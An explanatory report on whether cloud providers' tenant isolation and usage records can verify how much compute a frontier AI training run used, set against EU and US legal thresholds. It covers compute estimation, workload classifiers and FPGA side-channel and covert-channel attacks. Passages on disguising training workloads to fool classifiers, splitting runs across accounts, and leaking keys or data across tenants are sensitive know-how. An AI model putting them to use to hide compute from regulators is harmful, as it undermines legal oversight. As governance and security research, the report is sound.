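# Can cloud providers' tenant-isolation guarantees support attestation of compute used in frontier AI training?

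## The question and the terms it needs

Cloud computing companies rent out the machines in their data centres, often to several customers at once, and promise each customer that the others cannot read or disturb its work. Engineers call this tenant isolation. In the past few years, governments have begun to pass laws that apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) model only if its developer used more than a certain amount of computing to train it. Applying these laws requires someone to establish how much computing a developer used. Tenant isolation might help with that, but how much is an open question.

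Suppose a developer finishes training a large model and tells a regulator that the run stayed below the legal compute threshold. The developer rented its machines from a cloud provider, which backs the claim by stating that the developer had a certain number of chips for a certain number of weeks and no more. The regulator has not seen the machines or the logs, so it must decide whether to believe two companies that do business with each other.

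The customer in this story is the *tenant*, and any other customer on the same hardware is a *co-tenant*. The *provider* is the company that owns or operates the hardware and rents it out. The *verifier* is the outside party that judges the claim, here a regulator, though it could also be a treaty body. The provider hands over a *compute record*, a statement of how much computing was done, for whom, on which machines, when and where. A record alone rests on the provider's word. A record with evidence that the verifier can check is *compute-use attestation*. One candidate for such evidence is remote attestation, a signed report from a device that proves to a distant party the device's identity and what software is loaded on it.

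Isolation matters to the "for whom" part of the record. Suppose a record assigns 20,000 chips to one tenant for three months. That figure is too high if another customer's work ran on those chips during that time, and too low if some of the tenant's own work ran under another customer's name. A provider that keeps its customers properly apart can at least say which customer had which machines. But providers promise isolation to protect customers from each other, while the regulator worries that the customer or the provider may not be telling the truth.

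Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) have already considered using the provider as a go-between, in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They note that frontier development happens largely inside private companies, that authorities often depend on what those companies choose to tell them, and that the incentive to obscure the results is growing. They point to airlines, which are legally required to keep passenger records and check identities, and to banks, which do similar work against money laundering. Cloud providers already hold billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues judge that this is probably enough to tell a large training run from other work and to estimate how much computing it used. They do not think a provider can verify finer details, such as the type of training data, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

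The go-between is not always a separate company, however. Some AI firms run their own data centres, and others have exclusive partnerships with one of the large cloud companies. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover computing that a firm supplies to itself, so that firms can't avoid the rules because they aren't customers. This would close a legal gap, but the verifier would still have only one company's account to rely on instead of two.

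### Operation counts in law

In training, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, so that the model's outputs fit the training data better. A frontier training run is one of the largest, meant to produce a model among the most capable of its day. Such runs take place in data centres with tens of thousands of AI accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic AI needs. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU).

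The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, an integer of fixed length multiplied by a power of a fixed base, and adding or multiplying two such numbers is one operation. The EU's AI Act defines the term somewhat more broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The legal thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A single chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to reach the higher threshold, so developers spread the work over many chips.

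Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable models have a practical reason to count training operations. Capability is hard to measure, and nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, whereas a developer can forecast the operation count before training starts. Few companies can afford a training run with a high count, so a high threshold exempts the rest. The provider can also estimate the count without reading the customer's code. But the count is only a proxy for capability. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a threshold that once identified frontier models becomes less accurate.

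EU law explicitly treats the count as a proxy for capability. Under the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 cumulative operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold this way on other grounds. The article requires it to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. In April 2026 the journalist Bertuzzi (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The threshold was still the same in the July text.

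The American thresholds are ten times higher. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law firm counted only a handful of models above that threshold in July 2026, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York rewrote its act in March 2026 to follow California's closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state's Department of Financial Services now has broad powers to make further rules under the act. According to the same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws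 amount to a national standard in practice because the large developers operate in all three states.

At the federal level, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 operations for certain obligations, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A later Trump order created a voluntary regime for frontier models but set no compute figure and, according to Crowell & Moring, left the matter to the director of the National Security Agency.

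| Instrument | Threshold (operations) | Position in December 2026 | Who has to report | Source for the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | The model's developer | European Commission |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The model's developer | Cooley |
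| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The model's developer | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 | The model's developer | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 for certain obligations | No longer in force | Developers, and cloud providers for their foreign customers | Crowell & Moring |

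### Who has to report

In the EU AI Act, a "provider" is the person or company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of it becoming clear that the model will, and must include the information needed to demonstrate this. A data centre owner that does not also supply the model is not a provider in this sense, so the notification duty does not apply to it.

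The state laws also put their duties on developers, and the operation count hardly appears in them after the definitions. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so the total may build up over several separate jobs. The developer must then publish a transparency report covering such things as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but no developer has to include the number of operations.

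The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring a yearly audit by an independent auditor with access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The duty to hire an auditor starts in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company qualifies only if its training run is above 10^26, so a developer that puts its own total at 9 × 10^25 would not have to hire an auditor.

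Heim and colleagues describe how the US government, under Executive Order 14110, began to require cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. They proposed extending the provider's role to domestic customers at frontier scale. The order's rescission removed the basis for both the requirements and the proposed extension. None of the four current laws in the EU and the three states requires cloud providers to report a customer's training run.

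The developer in the opening example owes nobody a notification if it is telling the truth, but if it is lying, the regulator has to find out some other way. In the EU, the Commission may designate a model on its own initiative when it learns of one that nobody notified, and since August 2026 it can demand information and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but it still has to learn of the model first. The provider's records are one place outside the developer's own files where a large run leaves a trace, so their reliability matters legally, although the statutes do not mention it.

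### FPGAs, isolation and sharing

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) play little part in frontier training, but they provide a well-studied test of tenant isolation. Most chips have circuits fixed at manufacture, but an FPGA contains blocks of logic and a network of connections that the user can configure later by loading a file that defines a circuit. The user can overwrite that circuit with another. One region of the chip can also be reconfigured while the rest keeps running, which makes it practical to divide a single FPGA among customers. The provider assigns regions to customers and keeps control of one part, the *shell*, which manages memory, communication and the loading of designs.

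Zeitouni, Dessouky and Sadeghi (2020), in *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud*, distinguish two forms of sharing that people often confuse. In *temporal sharing*, tenants use the same chip one after another. In *spatial sharing*, several tenants have circuits in different regions of one chip at the same time. Spatial sharing appeals to providers because it gets more use out of an expensive device.

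The neighbours are separated by *logical isolation*, meaning configuration, access rules and software that stop one tenant from reading another's memory or changing its circuit. *Physical isolation* would mean that they share no hardware through which one could affect or observe the other. Two regions of one FPGA are not physically isolated, because they share a power supply. When one circuit works harder, the voltage shifts slightly, and a circuit elsewhere on the chip can detect the shift without breaking any access rule. In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) used measurements of such shifts to reconstruct colour images that a separate circuit on the same chip was processing, although machine learning filled in part of the detail.

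This evidence has two limits when applied to frontier AI. First, developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs and similar accelerators, not on shared FPGAs. Second, the commercial FPGA clouds do not use spatial sharing. Zeitouni and colleagues examined the services of Amazon, Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Telekom in 2020 and concluded from public information that each customer had exclusive use of its devices for the rental period. Etim and colleagues, writing in October 2026, report that Amazon's F1 service and its successor F2, which became generally available in December 2024, also assign each FPGA to one tenant at a time. They say that the attack they study is not yet directly possible on these services. Their demonstration ran on a small development board, under favourable measurement conditions.

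The FPGA research is still relevant to a verifier because logical separation alone protects mutually distrusting tenants on a spatially shared FPGA. By 2020, researchers had published attacks on the secrecy, integrity and availability of a co-tenant's work. Zeitouni and colleagues trace most of these attacks to two conditions: the tenants share a supply voltage, and each can load any circuit, even a malicious one. The attacks show that a provider can enforce all its access rules and still leave tenants connected through a part of the machine that those rules do not cover. They do not prove that a GPU cluster would fail in the same way, because GPU customers supply software and cannot load their own circuits, which makes the FPGA closer to a worst case.

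## How a cloud provider measures a training run

Isolation helps a provider identify whose work ran on a machine, but a compute record must also include how much work was done. No single meter in a data centre shows the total number of operations, so the provider has to work it out from other information. Heim and colleagues call this *compute accounting* and describe a theoretical method, which starts from what the customer rented, and an empirical method, which starts from measurements taken while the machines were running.

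### Starting from the rental record

The theoretical estimate is a single multiplication:

operations = number of chips × peak rate of one chip × time in seconds × utilization

The peak rate is the most operations per second that the chip can theoretically perform. Utilization is the fraction of that peak that the chip reaches in practice. It is well below 100%, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The provider's billing system shows how many chips the customer had and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes the peak rate. Neither source gives the utilization, so the provider assumes a value.

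The peak rate usually quoted for Nvidia's H100, a data centre GPU, is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 34% utilization, one chip performs about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 2.6 × 10^21 in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, therefore needs about 38,000 of these chips for 90 days. A run at the EU threshold needs about 3,800.

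Heim and colleagues give a figure of around 60,000 H100s for the same run, also using 90 days and 34%. They do not state the peak rate they used, but it works out at about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, less than two thirds of the usual figure. The difference would matter if a regulator screened only customers with at least 60,000 chips. At the usual peak rate, a customer with 40,000 H100s would pass 10^26 operations within the 90 days without being screened.

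Utilization is harder to determine than the peak rate because the provider cannot look it up. The table below assumes a rental of 38,000 H100s for 90 days and varies only the utilization and the number format.

| Utilization | Operations in 16-bit arithmetic | Operations in 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.73 × 10^26 | 1.46 × 10^26 |
| 34% | 0.99 × 10^26 | 1.99 × 10^26 |
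| 50% | 1.46 × 10^26 | 2.92 × 10^26 |
| 100% (a ceiling, out of reach in practice) | 2.92 × 10^26 | 5.84 × 10^26 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the same rental record is consistent with a run about 25% below the threshold and with one almost 50% above it. The provider cannot tell from the record alone which one took place.

The number format is a second unknown. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov writes that older chips usually work twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, and that Nvidia's newer Rubin chips work 4.4 times as fast. The EU's definition covers any operation on floating-point numbers, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. A provider that does not know which format its customer used could misestimate the compute by a factor of two on H100s, and by more on Rubin.

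Rental records are more useful for showing that a customer did not cross the threshold. Even at 100% utilization, it takes about 13,000 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 6,500 in 8-bit. A customer that had fewer than the 8-bit number, and used no other provider, cannot have crossed the threshold in that time. Most cloud customers are far below this level, so a provider could rule them out from billing records alone.

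### What providers already hold

Heim and colleagues list the kinds of data that could be used for such an estimate, and ask whether providers already collect them and whether a customer could falsify them. A *node* in the table is a single computer in the data centre, which may contain several accelerators.

| Kind of data | Do providers collect it? | Could the customer falsify it? | Possible use |
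|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information, such as name, billing address and IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it | Checking identity |
| Technical billing data, such as the hardware requested and the hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible | Counting operations; recognising the type of work |
| Cluster-level data, such as power consumption and traffic between nodes | Yes | To some extent, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in performance | The same |
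| Node-level data, such as how busy the accelerator's cores and memory are | Some do | The same | The same |
| The customer's code, data and training settings | No, by design | Not assessed | The same, and checking details such as the training data |

The billing data are the hardest for a customer to falsify, but they don't include utilization. The node-level data include it, but the customer's software affects them. The table also leaves out the provider, which writes all of these records and could alter any of them.

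Heim and colleagues compiled the list from conversations with providers and from published privacy policies, including those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave. They also held six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, and learned that providers often already collect cluster-level and node-level data to improve their services. No major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices its customers' use. Some bill by the second and others by the hour, and reservations can last for days or months. A regulator that wanted to rely on billing data would first have to find out how each provider produces it.

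### Measuring the machines

In the empirical method, the provider measures chip utilization instead of assuming it. It records what share of each accelerator's capacity was in use and for how long, adds this up over all the accelerators in the job, and multiplies by their peak capacity. With 38,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, the total reaches 10^26 operations at a utilization of 34.2%. If the provider measures 28%, plus or minus three percentage points, the total was below 10^26, but at 33% with the same margin of error, it could be above or below.

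A cloud provider can measure a training run's compute most directly from the accelerator's performance counters, which count events such as executed instructions. To read them, the provider needs privileged access to the node, for example through the hypervisor, the program that divides one computer among several customers. It may also need the manufacturer's own software. The flow of data into and out of the accelerator's memory gives a less direct estimate.

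The provider can take some measurements from outside the node. A working node draws much more power than an idle one, so the provider can estimate activity from its electricity use. But power does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, and the provider would have to calibrate the relationship for each type of device. The provider can also use network traffic to decide which chips to count together. Two nodes that exchange a lot of data are probably working on the same job, even if the provider doesn't know what the job is. Nodes cannot share a job if there is no connection between them.

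Detailed measurement can greatly slow the work being measured. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes an earlier monitoring system, WAVE, that read performance counters through a debugging tool and added between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time. No developer would accept that on a 90-day run. Rahman and Tajdari instead use nine simpler readings, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the GPU is. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation has these built in, and reading them once a second does not measurably slow the work. None of the nine is a count of operations, so a provider that relied on them would again need some calibration to convert the readings into a total number of operations.

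Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total, partly because a developer might divide one run among several accounts or providers. Executive Order 14110 also used a rate, requiring companies to report any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough networking. About 101,000 H100s reach that rate at their peak. The 38,000 in the example reach less than 40% of it, so a cluster large enough for a run of 10^26 operations in three months would not have been reportable. Heim and colleagues acknowledged at the time that the order would not capture every cluster capable of frontier training.

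### One customer, many jobs

Even if the provider has a good estimate of the total compute a customer used, the customer may have used it for one long training run, for several shorter ones, or to run a finished model for its own users. Heim and colleagues compare the total to a budget that the customer divides among its jobs. If the provider cannot see how the customer divided it, the total is an upper bound on the compute used in any single run.

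A developer can use this total to show that it stayed below a threshold, because no single run can exceed the total. A total above the threshold doesn't show that any run exceeded it, since the total may consist entirely of smaller runs. The bound also fails if the provider underestimates the total. A provider that assumes 34% utilization will report 0.99 × 10^26 operations for the 38,000 chips, but a single run at 50% would have used 1.46 × 10^26. To get a bound that always holds from rental records, the provider has to assume 100% utilization, which makes the bound almost three times as high as at 34%.

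The largest developers use so much compute that their total doesn't reveal the size of any single run. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. The run in the example takes about 82 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $250 million, or one fortieth of that quarter's spending. A company with that budget could exceed 10^26 operations in total many times over without any of its training runs reaching that number.

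The developer knows how it divided the total. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic already treats the allocation of its compute as one of three measures that the public should see. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of everything it runs, with the number of GPU-hours for every job. The sample entries also show the type of chip, which is needed to convert GPU-hours into operations. Such a log is again the developer's own account, but the provider could partly check it, because the entries have to add up to the provider's total. A developer could still describe a job wrongly, so the provider would also need its own way to recognise training.

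### Recognising training

Heim and colleagues call this *workload classification*. They divide work on AI models into design, training, enhancement and deployment. Enhancement means refining a trained model, for instance by fine-tuning it on a smaller data set, and deployment means using the finished model (inference). Most jobs are too small to be frontier training runs. In 2024 the researchers expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between the chips and little external traffic.

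A provider could write rules based on such features, or train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider first collect examples by running or simulating known jobs on each hardware configuration it offers. It would then ask large customers to declare what they are running, compare their declarations with the classifier's results, and investigate cases where the classifier's result is uncertain.

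The first results came from research computers. In 2022, Tang and colleagues released the MIT Supercloud Dataset, with technical readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI accelerators. That year, Weiss and colleagues used it to train classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to commercial data centres. Researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware configurations and with more uniform software and data than real customers have. A 5% error rate might also be too high when each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

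Rahman and Tajdari tested a wider range of hardware in 2026. They carried out 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data centre model. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Their classifier used the nine built-in readings to identify whether a GPU was being used for training, and it was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other runs as training. Accuracy fell on disguised workloads, to between 43% and 87% for the most difficult kinds that were not in the classifier's training data.

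False alarms would be a bigger problem for a provider with few training jobs than they were in this experiment, where more than 60% of the runs were training. If only 10 of a provider's 1,000 jobs were training, the classifier would, at the same error rates, find nearly all 10 but also flag about 30 of the other 990, so about three out of four alarms would be false. The provider can reduce false alarms by checking only customers with enough chips to matter. It can also require the classifier to give a higher probability of training before raising an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect providers to prefer a higher threshold, and a regulator looking for secret training to prefer a lower one.

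The experiment was also much smaller than a frontier run. All the runs together took about 117 GPU-hours, compared with 82 million for the example above, and none used more than eight GPUs. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of the training that used several GPUs at once, which is encouraging because frontier training always does. It was less reliable on hardware it had not been trained on. A classifier trained on one data centre GPU was consistently more than 90% accurate on another, but one trained on consumer GPUs was often less than 50% accurate on data centre GPUs. A provider would need examples from chips similar to its own, and someone would have to repeat the work for accelerators not made by Nvidia.

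All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. A tenant controls its own software but not the host's operating system or the hardware, so a provider monitoring a tenant can collect the readings itself. A regulator monitoring the hardware's owner is in a weaker position, because the owner controls all the software on the machine. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari require a hardware mechanism that stops the owner from switching off the readings, altering them, or sending the monitor fake ones. They say that their results depend on at least these guarantees and that software alone cannot provide them. They also checked the reported power draw against a separate meter at the wall socket for 49 workloads on a desktop computer.

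### Estimates from outside

Analysts without access to a provider's data have to guess much more. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 training operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the models below this figure include some that set new performance records. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that many were far below it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). In a LessWrong thread, backslashN adds that McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes training after the first stage, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model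 practises on problems and learns from feedback.

Nesov's comment shows how such an estimate goes wrong. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 650 billion parameters for each token and learned from 120 tokens per parameter, which makes 78 trillion tokens and about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov changed the guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which makes 27 trillion tokens and about 0.73 × 10^26 operations.

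The estimate fell by a factor of four, although the assumed model shrank by less than a third and the assumed ratio of tokens to parameters only halved. Errors in these two assumptions multiply, and model size enters the calculation twice because a larger model is also trained on more tokens. Nesov also changed the assumed number format from 8-bit to 16-bit, and the equivalent number of H100s fell from about 50,000 to about 25,000. A provider would have known the number of chips from the invoice.

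A regulator that relied on outside estimates could easily have put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. But Anthropic's correction is a developer's statement about its own training, and outsiders have no measurements to check it against. A compute record would have to support claims of this kind.

Reinforcement learning makes such a record harder to produce. Radar Digital reports, from Kaplan's figures, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The improvement came largely from later training, which California's law includes in the operation count. During reinforcement learning, a model spends part of its time producing answers, as it does in deployment, so a classifier may not recognise all of this work as training. Heim and colleagues thought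 classification was likely to be feasible for large first-stage training and for inference. Rahman and Tajdari's list of ordinary training runs has no category for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's figures also suggest that a threshold of 10^26 operations now misses some of the most capable models. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that an equally good model would take about a third of that with the methods developed in 2026. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed reducing the threshold for large developers to a tenth, according to 自由時報. If the threshold were reduced that far, the run in the example would need only 3,800 H100s. Many more customers can rent a cluster of that size, so providers would have to measure and classify more companies' work, and would raise more false alarms at any given error rate.

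## How isolation on shared FPGAs works and where it has failed

Providers share an FPGA through partial reconfiguration, which changes one region of the chip at a time. The provider first loads a static region, which stays the same while the chip is in use, and sets aside one or more reconfigurable regions. Each reconfigurable region takes its own configuration file, called a partial bitstream. When a tenant leaves, the provider loads the next tenant's file into the empty region while the other tenants' circuits keep running.

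The static region contains the shell. According to *A Visionary Look at the Security of Reconfigurable Cloud Computing* (Stojilović, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2023), a shell often includes the connection to the host computer, the interface to the board's memory, and the logic that monitors the chip's health and loads designs. On Amazon's FPGA machines, the shell takes up about 20% of the chip. A tenant's circuit can reach the outside world only through the shell. On a shared chip, the provider also has to translate memory addresses so that each tenant can reach only its own part of the memory.

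The provider decides which circuits may run. *Denial-of-Service on FPGA-based Cloud Infrastructures* (La, Pham and colleagues, 2021) describes four barriers on Amazon's F1 service. Amazon inspects each design, generates the bitstream itself, blocks direct access to the chip's configuration port, and monitors the chip while it runs. For the inspection, the customer submits a netlist, which lists the circuit's components and their connections. Amazon checks, among other things, that the netlist is complete, fits the shell, and contains no combinational loops. In such a loop, the output of some logic feeds straight back into its own input, so the signal can flip between 0 and 1 several billion times a second, while ordinary FPGA designs run at a few hundred million cycles a second. Thousands of these loops together draw a lot of power, and even one can serve as a voltage or temperature sensor.

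Most of the published attacks left the shell's rules on memory and communication intact and went through the power supply instead.

### Why a shared power supply carries information

Transistors draw current when they switch between 0 and 1. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the usual formula for the power this takes:

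power = α × C × V² × f

Here f is the clock frequency, V is the supply voltage, and C is the capacitance, which determines how much charge moves at each switch. The factor α is the fraction of time the transistors are switching. It depends on the data, because some calculations change more bits than others. A circuit's power use therefore varies slightly with the numbers it is processing.

All regions of an FPGA draw their current through one network, made up of a voltage regulator, capacitors that hold a small reserve, and a grid of metal connections. The network loses some voltage on the way:

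voltage drop = I × R + L × dI/dt

I is the current, R is the network's resistance, and L is its inductance. The first term grows with the current, and the second with how quickly the current changes. The regulator and capacitors even out slow changes but, as Zeitouni and colleagues explain, cannot respond to changes that take only picoseconds (trillionths of a second), so the voltage briefly shifts in other regions as well.

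Logic runs more slowly at a lower voltage. A tenant can detect this slowdown by timing a signal inside its own region, and can use the timings to tell when a co-tenant's circuit is very active. Stojilović and colleagues consider this leakage almost impossible to eliminate, because every real power network has some resistance, capacitance and inductance.

The same connection lets a tenant do damage. If its circuit suddenly draws a large current, the voltage falls for its neighbours and their signals slow down. If a signal arrives after the clock tick, the circuit stores a wrong value. An even larger current resets the regulator and stops the whole chip. In security terms, reading a neighbour's activity breaches *confidentiality*, causing wrong results breaches *integrity*, and stopping the chip breaches *availability*.

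### Two tenants on one chip

Researchers often test isolation with AES, a widely used cipher, because they can easily check whether they have found the key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, far too many to try. But an attacker who has recorded the voltage during many encryptions can test one byte of the key at a time, by comparing the recordings with the voltages expected for each of the byte's 256 possible values. Testing all 16 bytes this way takes 4,096 guesses. Each recording is called a trace, and the number of traces needed to find the key is a rough measure of how badly a chip leaks.

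In the survey by Zeitouni and colleagues, the fewest traces needed to recover an AES key is 5,000. Schellenberg and colleagues achieved this in 2018 on a Xilinx Spartan 6, a small FPGA, with the AES circuit running at 24 MHz. Zhao and Suh needed only about nine encryptions on average to recover a 1,024-bit private key for RSA, another common cipher, although a strip of unused logic separated their sensors from the victim. Long wires that run side by side also leak, because a signal on one slightly changes the speed of a signal on the other. Recovering an AES key this way took 233,000 encryptions on an Intel Cyclone IV, and the attack works only if the attacker's wire lies within two wires of the victim's.

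Krautter and colleagues built a circuit on an Intel Cyclone V that drew bursts of current through the power network, causing a neighbouring AES circuit to produce wrong results. They used those results to work out the key, so an attack on integrity also broke confidentiality. The attack had a 93% success rate and needed about 18,000 encrypted messages on average. In a similar experiment on a Xilinx Virtex 7, a random number generator meant to produce secret keys began to give biased output. Neural networks have been harder to disturb, which Stojilović and colleagues attribute to redundancy in the models and to the spare time that design tools leave in each clock cycle.

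These were laboratory experiments on separate boards, and it was unclear whether the attacks would work on a large chip in a data centre. In 2020, Glamočanin, Coulon and colleagues tried one on an Amazon F1 machine (*Are Cloud FPGAs Really Vulnerable to Power Analysis Attacks?*). Amazon gives each F1 chip to one customer, so the researchers put both the AES circuit and the sensor into their own design, with a column of unused blocks in between. The sensor could give readings from 1 to 159 but produced only five different values. The researchers still recovered all 16 bytes of the key with 500,000 traces, about 100 times as many as on the Spartan 6.

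They then repeated two versions of the analysis 30 times, restarting the machine each time in case Amazon assigned them another chip. They recovered the whole key in 42% of the attempts. Their attack was easier than a real one would be, because the AES circuit signalled to the sensor when each encryption began. The result shows that the leak exists on a commercial cloud chip, but not that a stranger could have exploited it there.

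In *LeakyDSP* (2025), Zhang, Zou and colleagues built a new kind of sensor from the FPGA's arithmetic blocks, which were not the main focus of existing bitstream checks. On a small Basys3 board, they recovered a full AES key from between 25,000 and 58,000 traces, depending on the sensor's position on the chip. A conventional sensor needed 51,000 in the one position they tried. When they raised the AES circuit's speed from 20 to 100 MHz, their sensor needed 78,000 traces even in its best position. Cloud accelerators often run faster than 100 MHz, so attacking one would probably take even more traces.

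AI workloads also leak information. Stojilović and colleagues report that researchers recovered black-and-white images from a simple neural network on F1. In 2026, Etim and colleagues reconstructed colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas earlier attacks with on-chip sensors had produced grey images of 28 by 28. But the victim's circuit contained only the network's first layer, which processes the raw pixels, and the attackers already knew the network's design. Nobody has used such a sensor to follow the training of a large model.

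Tenants who cooperate can do much more than a tenant who spies. A *covert channel* is a hidden link between two parties the system is supposed to keep apart. Here, one party switches a circuit that draws a lot of power on and off, and the other reads the voltage. Large cloud FPGAs contain several separate pieces of silicon in one package, and a provider might give each piece to a different tenant. Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer sent data between two such pieces at 488,000 bits per second on Amazon F1 and 781,000 on Huawei's service, again with both ends under their control.

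### Separate boards on one power supply

Distance greatly weakens the signal. When Schellenberg and colleagues put the sensor and the AES circuit on separate chips on the same board, they needed 2.5 million traces, 500 times as many as when both were on one chip.

Researchers have sent about 6 bits per second between two FPGA boards that share only an external power supply, with error rates of up to 10%. They reached the same speed from a CPU to an FPGA, and 2 bits per second from a GPU to an FPGA. At 6 bits per second, a 128-bit key takes about 20 seconds to send, but a gigabyte of model weights would take more than 40 years. The experiment worked only in a laboratory, where no other machines were adding noise to the same supply.

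### One tenant after another

Temporal sharing prevents attacks that need two tenants on the chip at once, but one tenant's work can leave physical effects that the next tenant can measure.

Heat is the shortest-lived of these. Tian and Szefer used FPGAs at a research computing centre in Texas to show that one tenant can warm up a chip and leave, and the next tenant can read its temperature. Zeitouni and colleagues put the speed at one bit every 6.64 minutes with a two-minute gap between tenants, while other researchers describe the same work as sending hundreds of bits over a few minutes. The two tenants must cooperate and get the same chip one after the other, and the chip returns to its normal temperature within minutes.

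Data in an FPGA board's memory chips last longer, but they fade unless a controller refreshes the chips regularly. On many boards this controller is a circuit on the FPGA, so it disappears when a tenant logs out and the system clears the FPGA. Zhang, Madabhushi and colleagues (2024), in *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms*, measured how fast the data then fade on the Open Cloud Testbed, a public research platform. They wrote four gigabytes of data, logged out, and logged in again as the next user, which took a little over 17 minutes on average.

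After 18 minutes, about 86% of the bits were still correct. Fewer than 1% of the 32-bit words were intact, because a single wrong bit corrupts a word, but a photograph stored in the memory was still recognisable. The researchers found that data stayed usable for well over twenty minutes. They add that data could last indefinitely on a spatially shared chip, because the controller keeps running for the other tenants and so keeps refreshing a departed tenant's data.

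The most persistent effect comes from wear. A transistor that holds the same value for a long time becomes slightly slower, then partly recovers once the value changes. Zeros and ones wear different transistors, which recover at different speeds, so the recovery shows which value a wire used to carry. In *Pentimento* (2023), Drewes, Althoff and colleagues tested this on F1 by holding random values on 64 wires for 200 hours. They then loaded a design that stood in for the next tenant's and measured the wires once an hour for 25 hours. Wires that had carried ones behaved differently from wires that had carried zeros. Amazon's procedure for wiping the chip did not prevent this.

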